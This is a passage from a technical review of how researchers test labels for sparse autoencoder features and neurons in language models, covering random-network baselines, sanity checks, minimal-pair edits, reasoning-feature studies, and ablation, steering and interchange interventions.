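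Ma and colleagues also change the labels. They break each label into components, so that a feature with several meanings can have several descriptions, and refine the result step by step. They report that this method produces better labels and that their close negatives reveal biases in existing labels.

### Scores for untrained networks

A label that also passes the test on close negatives is a good description of when the feature is active, but the feature may still have nothing to do with what the model learned. To find out how much of a typical score comes from training, Heap and colleagues applied the usual procedure to networks that had learned nothing.

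The researchers trained SAEs on models from the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else. A third was Pythia before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared, so that two occurrences of "small" had unrelated embeddings.

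The researchers picked 100 random features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge rated a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped across layers, and only the control scored about 0.5.

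This happens because a random network is still consistent. The word "small" enters it as the same list of numbers each time, and the layers scramble those numbers in the same way, so an SAE can still pick the word out. One feature of a random network was active on "small" in a notice about dog parks and in a message from someone who wanted something small and inexpensive. Its label mentioned adjectives describing size. A judge can easily use a label like that, even though the random network can't do anything useful with the activations.

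Heap and colleagues found that random and trained networks had similar average scores but differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most features at every layer were active on one token or a handful. In the trained model, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers respond to ideas that people can express in many different words. Some of the trained model's features had both a wide spread and a high score, while none in the random networks seemed to have both.

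Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The first result fits with what Heap and colleagues saw in the smallest Pythia models, where the random versions scored lower, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. They explain the second by the difference between chess and language. A rare word usually has a distinct meaning, so just keeping words apart produces features that people can name, but a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything rare in the input.

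The experiment shows that a high average score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned. The labels can still be correct, since a feature in a random network can respond to "small" just as its label says. The experiment also doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this. Two networks can have the same average score over 100 features even if some features in one are far more interesting than any in the other.

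Still, some of the labels from the random networks were clearly wrong. One feature was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, but its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which rules out very little.

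### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and SAEs of 73,728 features. As explained earlier, the encoder determines when a feature is active and the decoder gives it a direction. The researchers made three handicapped versions:

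- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

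They scored the labels with a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 top-activating examples, and a second copy used the label to separate 50 active excerpts from 50 random inactive ones. The best handicapped version had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

The other two headline comparisons don't involve labels. In probing, the researchers find the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and then measure how accurately that feature classifies new texts. In causal editing, they transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Here are the results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, together with explained variance, which measures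 how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's activations (1 is perfect):

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The comparisons that people quote from this paper, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, come from different handicapped versions of the SAE. The version with a frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on causal editing, while the version with a soft-frozen decoder nearly matched it on causal editing but did much worse on probing. Across all the models and SAE types in the main comparison, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even though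 each version had only three training runs. "Nearly match" is fair for the best baseline on each test, but training usually helped.

In two of the three random baselines, the encoder had the usual training. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes, so good label scores for those two versions are less surprising than the word "random" suggests. In the third version, the researchers froze the encoder, and only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

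The soft-frozen decoder also has a lot of freedom. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a meaningful one can therefore turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6. That is a strong resemblance, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary true feature exactly, but a feature may not need an exact match to do well on these tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the causal editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Both were still closer to the trained SAE's scores than one would expect if the tests measured learned directions.

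The number of features is probably part of the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any given concept by chance, and probing then selects the best of them. The label test has a different problem, which is that its inactive excerpts are random, so it rarely penalises a broad label. Some of the high-scoring labels from the handicapped SAEs were broad, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

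Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAE labels can't be justified by saying that SAEs capture concepts in groups of features, because people label and steer features individually. They also repeated the probing test with the best five features for each concept instead of the best one. Trained SAEs beat the best handicapped version by 3.0% to 7.9%, a lead the researchers consider too small to support the idea that groups of features capture the concepts.

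Nobody knows the true features in a real model's activations, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The paper's first version, from February 2026, reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of these directions while explaining 71% of the variance. It concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms.

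In the revised version, which is more careful, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Three of the four types of SAE recovered 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them the most often active, but the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When the researchers made all the directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. TopK did not keep this advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions were again competitive.

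The artificial test is still relevant to labels because an SAE can rebuild activations fairly accurately even if most of its directions differ from the ones that generated the data. A team could therefore be carefully labelling units that the model doesn't have. How often this happens in real models is unknown. The artificial directions switch on independently, whereas topics in real text tend to occur together.

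### One label for many features

Accurate labels can still be ambiguous. McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand for the project Sparse Feature Circuits. The features came from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M and had only 235 different labels. More than 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features from 18 different places in the two models.

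McCann measures the ambiguity in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one feature among *N* = 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. The average number of bits that a label provides is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of features with label *a*. A label that belongs to one feature leaves no doubt, because log₂ 1 is zero. "Plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates, or 6.66 bits of doubt. Averaged over all 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 bits and leave 2.85, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

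The corpus is not a typical sample. Of its 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural, including "plural subjects", "singular animate nouns" and "promotes plural verbs", and those 13 labels cover 307 of the 722 features. The other two are "he" and "she". That is what one would expect if the original researchers were studying how a model makes a verb agree with its subject and labelled whichever features took part. McCann makes a similar point about Gemma, where more labels are shared, and attributes this largely to the number of features the corpus contains from one conceptual area. The 82% therefore says little about how often labels would coincide in a random sample of features. (There is also a small unexplained gap in the data: the preprint counts 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747, and mentions only one duplicate.)

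McCann expects automated labels to be shared more often, but did not measure this. Counting identical labels might not reveal it. The automated labels that Heap and colleagues print often have 20 words or more, and labels that long will rarely be identical even if they are equally vague.

A label can be accurate even when many features share it. All 101 "plural nouns" features may respond to plural nouns, and a model might have good reason to represent them at many layers. McCann calls such cases benign. But the claim that a model uses "the plural-nouns feature" is ambiguous, because the label doesn't identify which of the 101 is meant, and results from an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

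Ordinary scores can't detect the problem. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test excerpts, detection must give them the same score. McCann suggests a discrimination score, which tests whether a label separates a feature from its closest neighbours:

1. Find the features that are active on the most similar set of texts. McCann measures the similarity of two features by dividing the number of texts on which both are active by the number on which at least one is.
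2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, only the original feature is active on one text and only the neighbour on the other.
3. Give a judge the original feature's label and have it rate how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
4. Calculate how often the judge gives the higher rating to the text that activates the original feature.

When feature 2,071 is compared with a neighbour that responds to cancelled flights, the label "travel disruption" gives the judge no basis for preferring a late train to a cancelled flight, so it should score about 0.5. The label "train delays" should score close to 1. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, or 32 comparisons per feature, but has not yet tried the method on real labels.

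A low discrimination score would also be hard to interpret. Two features might differ only in which borderline sentences happen to activate them, and then no accurate label could separate them. McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, has a worse version of this problem. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. An accurate "plural nouns" label shared by 100 features would lose 99% of its score, but rewording it slightly for each feature would avoid the penalty.

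In this corpus, some of the detail missing from the labels is in notes that the labelers wrote on 70 features. More than half of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Among the "plural nouns" features, one note mentions algebra, another scientific text, and another several languages. Researchers could use these notes to choose further inputs for testing a label, but a database that stores only the short label omits them.

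## Testing a label by changing the input

Label scores depend on what the corpus contains, and in ordinary text many properties tend to occur together. A report of a late train usually includes the word "late", an apology and a complaint, so a feature that responds to any one of these will be active on the report. To find out which one the feature responds to, a researcher can write a minimal pair, or two texts that differ in only one property, and compare the feature's activation on each.

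Suppose the first text for feature 2,071, the invented "train delays" feature, is "The 7.42 to Leeds is running forty minutes late". If the label is right, replacing "forty minutes late" with "exactly on time" should switch the feature off. Replacing "The 7.42 to Leeds" with "The parcel van" should also switch it off, and if it doesn't, the feature probably responds to lateness in general. The feature should stay on if another edit removes the word "late" but keeps the delay, as in "The 7.42 to Leeds has still not left, and it is twenty past eight".

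Since the researcher keeps everything else fixed, any difference in activation must come from the edit. This is causal evidence about what activates the feature, but a feature could pass every test of this kind and still have no effect on the model's output.

Anthropic ran a test like this on directions it had labelled with emotions. In one set of prompts, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the dose changes. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the model's response and the "calm" direction became less active. Frightening vocabulary can't explain this, because only a number changed. The "afraid" direction might still be responding to large numbers rather than danger. A second test could check this by varying a number that is safer when larger, such as the hours since the last dose.

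### Candidates for a reasoning feature

The most detailed study of this kind, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is about reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several groups have looked for SAE features that are more active on chains of thought than on other text, and have interpreted them as features for reasoning. But words like "wait", "let's" and "therefore" are also common in chains of thought, so these features may be responding to the words instead. The paper illustrates the problem with two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but doesn't describe backtracking.

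Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the vocabulary. (Two of them, George Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi, also worked on the close negatives described earlier.) They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
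- **Non-spurious correlation:** it is not active on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing the logic.

The study covers 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset or the method of ranking features. In each one, the researchers compared 1,000 chains of thought, about either mathematics or general questions, with 1,000 passages from a general text corpus. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation on it. They then ranked the features, usually by Cohen's *d*:

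$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two kinds of text, and *s* is the standard deviation within each kind, pooled across both. The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. Their mean *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, which is a medium to large difference by the usual conventions. The remaining experiments tested why the candidates separated the two kinds of text.

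### Inserting the associated tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it was most active in the chains of thought and inserted a few of them into the ordinary passages, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They used eight methods of insertion, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding short sequences of two or three tokens. They then compared 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, recalculated Cohen's *d*, and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

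They call a feature "token-driven" if *d* is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5, provided that the result is statistically significant. The rest are "context-dependent". The results varied a lot between models (s1K is the mathematics dataset, and General Inquiry is the one with general questions):

| Model and layer | Dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
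|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

The inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and the range widens to between 43% and 96% when the other eight are included. Even small effects count towards these ranges. Over the main configurations together, 44% of candidates were token-driven, 12% partially so and 18% weakly so. In the two older Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% were token-driven, so their candidates depend much less on a few words.

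Activation can rise after insertion without reaching the level that reasoning produces. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the mean activation rose from 417 to 550 after insertion, almost the 558 found on chains of thought. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on chains of thought. A few very active features seem to account for much of the mean.

Keeping the best of eight results would not produce many effects by chance, because there are 500 passages on each side. If insertion did nothing, *d* would vary by about 0.06 from sampling alone. A value of 0.2 is more than three times that, and fewer than one feature in a hundred should reach it even with eight attempts. Ma and colleagues also report no control with random tokens, which is a more serious gap. In the one configuration for which they break down the methods, putting tokens at the start of the passage worked best in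 about 70% of cases. Three stray words at the start of a text are odd in themselves, and some features may respond to the oddness. Inserting three unrelated words in the same place would show how many do.

### Searching for counterexamples

Inserted tokens had little or no effect on the context-dependent features, which might therefore respond to something deeper than vocabulary. In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these 364 features with the help of a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. The procedure was the same for each:

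1. Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and some chains of thought on which it was very active, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
2. It wrote five texts that had the pattern but supposedly no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation was more than half its highest value on the original reasoning.
3. It also wrote five paraphrases of the original reasoning in other words. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation was less than 5% of that highest value.
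4. It repeated the process until it had three of each, for up to ten rounds, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also rejected all 126 features tested in the other configurations.

Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B is very active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", both when the model works out how many marbles Olivia has and when someone needs to wipe crumbs off a table. When Gemini rewrote the marble problem to begin with "Start by noting the 7 marbles", the feature was almost inactive, even though the new version still added 7 and 2 to get 9. These results fit the label "the phrase 'First, I need to'" but not the label "reasoning".

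Other counterexamples are weaker because the supposedly non-reasoning texts contain some reasoning. In the text for one feature, someone assembling a bookshelf has to work out which board is the bottom piece and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes. In the text for another, a prisoner has to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return and plans how to open the grate. A feature for planning ought to be active on both texts.

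Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault. Feature 491 is active on chains of thought that plan an answer, such as one listing which aspects of AI ethics to consider. One paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. It keeps a conclusion but drops the planning, so a feature that tracks planning should be inactive on it. This paraphrase therefore doesn't support the verdict on feature 491, though the verdict may well be right, since the feature is also active when the same stock phrases appear in a plan for arranging a bookshelf.

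Three failures of each kind show that a label has exceptions, but not how often it fails on ordinary text, which Huang and colleagues measured with precision and recall. Still, the failures were not hard to find. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 115 needed no more than two, so at least three of at most ten attempts succeeded for each kind of failure. The study lacks a comparison with labels that people already trust. If the label of a feature for Asian food failed just as quickly when a language model searched for counterexamples, the result would be weaker evidence about reasoning in particular.

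### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up verbal cues. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**<sub>1</sub> is the direction of a cue that appears in every chain of thought, such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The random vector **g** represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as phrasing and division into steps. It spreads evenly over *k* − 1 further directions, all perpendicular to each other and to **v**<sub>1</sub>. Its average squared length is one, so *b* sets the size of the varying part.

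The SAE in this model is ideal, with a feature for each of the *k* directions. It could rebuild **h** perfectly without the penalty on active features, which has the same form as in the SAE loss given earlier. Because the directions are perpendicular, the best value of each feature is the amount of **h** along its direction, moved towards zero by λ/2. If the original amount is smaller than λ/2, the feature is off.

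The cue lies along a single direction, so it loses λ/2 once. The varied part is divided among *k* − 1 directions, and the typical amount along each is *b*/√(*k* − 1). The more directions there are, the smaller these amounts become, while the threshold stays at λ/2. Dividing the threshold by the typical amount gives

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the SAE recovers, on average, at most a share 2φ(*u*)/*u* of the varied part's squared length, where φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*. This falls very quickly as *u* grows. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.25:

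| | 16 varied directions | 144 varied directions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount along each direction | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| *u* | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a given feature is off | 68% | 99.7% |
| Upper limit on the recovered share of the varied part | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| Exact recovered share | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Recovered share of the cue | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The exact shares, from a formula in the proof, are even lower than the limit. In this example, the cue and the varied part are equally large on average, but with 144 directions the SAE keeps more than half of the cue and almost none of the varied part. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest features.

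The theorem favours whatever is stable over whatever varies, and it merely assumes that the stable part is a word. If a language model had one direction that was active during all multi-step reasoning, whatever the wording, the SAE would keep it just as easily as "wait". The theory excludes this possibility because its varied part averages zero along every direction, which leaves no single direction apart from the cue for a reasoning feature to follow. Real SAEs also learn their directions from data and could give separate features to common kinds of reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as a simplified motivation for the experiments, and it seems fair to treat it as no more than that.

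### Whether the tests are fair to reasoning features

The criteria are deliberately strict, but the choice of candidates may matter more. Besides ranking highly, a feature needed a score of at least 0.6 for separating chains of thought from ordinary text. The score is the probability that a random chain of thought activates the feature more than a random ordinary passage does, with ties counted as half. Suppose a feature detects backtracking perfectly, and backtracking occurs in 5% of the chains of thought and never in ordinary text. The feature would score only 0.525 and be excluded before the first test. To reach 0.6, it would have to be active on at least 20% of the chains of thought.

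The 64-token limit adds to this. If truncating a chain of thought means keeping its opening, the researchers mostly saw text describing what the model was about to do. Many of the published examples do contain phrases like "Initially, I need to examine". Features for such phrases were much more likely to be selected than features for checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against general "reasoning" labels than against labels for particular kinds of reasoning.

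An inserted "therefore" might also put the model into the same internal state as a real argument does, because the word signals a conclusion and a model that predicts the next token well presumably has to account for that. A feature for that state should then become active, but under the insertion test it would count as responding only to the word. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cues and reasoning are often coupled and do not treat them as opposites.

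Other inputs could help distinguish a word detector from a feature for the state the word produces. "The word 'therefore' has nine letters" contains the cue but gives no reason to expect a conclusion. Checking the tokens after the cue would also help, since a word detector should switch off there while a feature for an ongoing inference should stay on. The researchers kept only the highest activation in each text, which hides this difference. Their paraphrases are more useful, because reasoning without the usual words should still activate a feature for reasoning. Feature 4010 fails that test, regardless of how "First, I need to" affects the model.

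Reasoning might also be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule this out, and two other studies make it plausible that SAEs can capture more than the cues. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained an SAE on whole reasoning steps and used a small network to predict, from many of its features together, whether a step was correct and whether it was logical. The network's accuracy was at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer. This shows that the features encode something about the quality of a step, but not that the model uses it.

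Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. After they removed the cue words from reasoning texts, the best of these SAEs still detected 66% of the backtracking, while two ordinary token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Interpreting the detection rate also requires the false-alarm rate, because a detector that is always on would find every case. But the contrast suggests that some of the failures Ma and colleagues found come from training SAEs on single tokens, and that the model's activations carry information about backtracking even without the cue words.

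### What the criticised papers can say in reply

The researchers Ma and colleagues criticise do not seem to have published a reply. They could point out that the study tested new candidates rather than the individual features named in their papers. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, for example, used its own measure, ReasonScore, to select features that are active when a model uses vocabulary associated with human reasoning. The researchers' hypothesis was that these words mark moments of real reasoning inside the model. That hypothesis predicts that the features will respond to the words, so the insertion test alone would not refute it, though a paraphrase test might.

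They could also appeal to effects on the model's output. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that copying a small set of feature values from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one made the answer more likely. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) raised accuracy by 7 percentage points by steering with features selected for promoting keywords of particular reasoning strategies.

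Ma and colleagues saw no such benefit when they steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three candidates. On 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The fall to 13.6% is large and leaves the model doing worse than guessing among four options, though they summarise the results as minimal changes or degradations. They increased each feature by twice its highest normal activation, which may simply have damaged the model, and they did not try weaker steering or removing the features.

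They argue that even if amplifying a feature led the model to more correct answers, this would not show that the feature represents reasoning. A feature that only detects "wait" could, when amplified, make the model write "wait" more often. Because the model already tends to go back over its work after that word, it might then get more answers right. Better evidence would be an intervention that made the model reconsider a faulty step without making it more likely to write "wait".

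## Testing a label by intervening inside the model

Editing the input shows what activates a feature, but not whether anything later in the model depends on it. To find that out, researchers change the feature itself while the model runs. The weights, the input text and everything the model has already computed stay the same. The later layers then run as usual, and the researchers compare the output with that of a normal run.

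For an SAE feature, the edit looks like this:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here **x** is the model's activation, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of feature *i*, and **v**<sub>i</sub> is the feature's direction. The edit changes the feature's contribution from *f<sub>i</sub>* to a new value, *c*, and leaves the rest of **x** unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To edit a neuron, researchers overwrite its activation with *c*. Ablation, steering and interchange interventions all make this edit, but they differ in where *c* comes from, which determines what conclusions a result can support.

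### Ablation

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero or to its average. Suppose feature 2,071, an invented feature labelled "train delays", has an activation of 8 on the last word of "The 7.42 to Leeds is running forty minutes late". A researcher sets the activation to zero and lets the model continue the text. If the model becomes much less likely to mention a missed meeting, that prediction depended on the feature.

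The choice between zero and the average can change an experiment's result. If every prompt is about a late train, the feature's average over those prompts might also be about 8, so replacing 8 with the average would change almost nothing. Using the average removes only the differences between prompts, while using zero removes the feature altogether and may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. For example, zeroing Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons affected the answers far more than swapping in values from other questions did.

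An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model does not use the feature, because another part of the model may carry the same information.

### Steering

In steering, the researcher chooses *c*, often as a multiple of the feature's normal activation. Multiplying only works if the feature is already active, so the researcher has to set a positive value directly to make the model bring up late trains in a recipe. If the recipe then mentions a cancelled train, raising the feature was enough to produce the topic at that strength and in that text. This doesn't show that the feature has the same effect at its normal strength.

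Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, steered neurons in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to identify the state as Texas. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer and found 257 that contributed heavily. From these they picked 23 with meaningful automated labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

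Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. We would expect this if the label were accurate, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. The evidence for the "state" label was weaker, because steering that group never changed the model's top answer. Its neurons may respond to states, as the label indicates, without having much influence on this answer.

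Arora and colleagues also steered one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that a single neuron can have a large effect, but "Texas" is also the intermediate answer, which Yavuz found to be the typical mistake of small models on two-step questions. Steering other influential neurons by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to this neuron.

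### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, *c* is the value that the feature takes on a different input. Huang and colleagues explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with Y + 1. To test whether a neuron carries the year:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Start a run on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is".
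3. When the model reaches the neuron, overwrite its activation with the recorded value and let the run finish.
4. Read the answer.

| Answer to the base prompt | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The neuron carries the year, and the model uses it to answer |
| 2024 | The neuron doesn't carry the year, or the model doesn't depend on this neuron for it |
| Anything else | The neuron affects the answer, but not by carrying the year |

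An ablation can't distinguish the first row from the third. If zeroing the neuron made the model answer "1987", the neuron might have carried the year or might just have kept the calculation working. Damaging the model is unlikely to make it answer "2001", although later research has found ways a swap can misleadingly produce the expected answer.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a condition that a neuron *a* must meet to count as a causal mediator of the concept in its label:

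$$\tau\big(M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big), \qquad z = \mathrm{GetVals}\big(M(s), a_t\big)$$

*M*(*s*) is the model's run on the source prompt *s*, and *z* is the activation of the neuron at token position *t* in that run. The left-hand side is the run on the base prompt *b* with *z* swapped in. The function τ extracts the relevant behaviour, here the predicted year. After the swap, the model must give the same answer to the base prompt as it would to the source prompt. This must hold for every pair of prompts built from the template. The model must also already solve the task perfectly, so that a failure is evidence about the neuron rather than the model's arithmetic.

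Swapping a neuron's value between prompts with different years tests whether the neuron encodes a particular year, which is a stricter claim than most labels make. Suppose a neuron has an activation of exactly 5 on every year and zero on everything else. The label "years" describes it perfectly, and the model might well use it to recognise that a year is present. But swapping its value between 2000 and 2023 replaces 5 with 5, so the neuron fails the test. Testing whether it signals the presence of any year would require a source prompt with something else in place of the year, such as "college".

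### What the 2023 labels predicted

Huang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, after measuring the labels' precision and recall. They chose six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals), which cover about 80,000 labels, 27% of the total. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve. One task is to convert two miles into kilometres, another is to name the capital of Canada, and another is to continue "Alice didn't come because" with "she". Each task had 256 random pairs of base and source prompts.

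The researchers swapped neurons in groups because they expected each concept to be spread over many neurons. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. The score was the percentage of pairs for which the model gave the source's answer. They compared choosing neurons by label with choosing them at random and with a correlation baseline, which picked neurons that were very active on the concept's words in the test prompts and less active on the other words.

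On most tasks, using labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random, and the correlation baseline did far better than both. Only labels about numbers beat random choice, and they still did much worse than the correlation baseline.

The comparison put labels for the rarer concepts at a disadvantage. Plurals account for 0.1% of the labels, or about six neurons in a layer of 6,400, but the smallest group the researchers swapped was 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons. Most neurons in that group would therefore have had other labels. This shortage can't explain the results for verbs and locations, which account for 9% and 4% of the labels.

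The correlation baseline, like the labels, uses only activations, yet it found neurons with strong effects. It had the advantage of using the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from excerpts of ordinary text. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these particular labels than against using activations to find important neurons.

### Whether neurons were the wrong unit

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by correlation produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, but that was still 1,280 neurons. Swapping middle or later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several together. They concluded that single neurons are probably not the best unit for studying causal effects, because a concept can be spread over many of them.

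Arora and colleagues have since made a case for using neurons. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves a model's ability to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of this ability, and SAE features did no better for the same number of units. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from using a different set of activations. In each layer, a block called the MLP computes a long list of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter list that it passes on. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the shorter list. Using the longer one made the set of units needed about 100 times smaller.

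This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 results, since GPT-4's labels were already for neurons from the longer list. The larger difference is that Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and then read the labels, while Huang and colleagues started from the labels. Single neurons may often be poor units, but the 2023 experiment can't show that on its own, because many of the neurons Huang and colleagues picked had the wrong labels.

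### Choosing features by their effect

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already used this order for SAE features. They first found the features that affect a behaviour, then labelled them by what activates them or what they make the model predict. The 722 labels that McCann analysed come from their project.

To measure a feature's effect, they need a number that describes the behaviour. For verb agreement, it is

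$$m(x) = \log P(\text{“are”} \mid x) - \log P(\text{“is”} \mid x)$$

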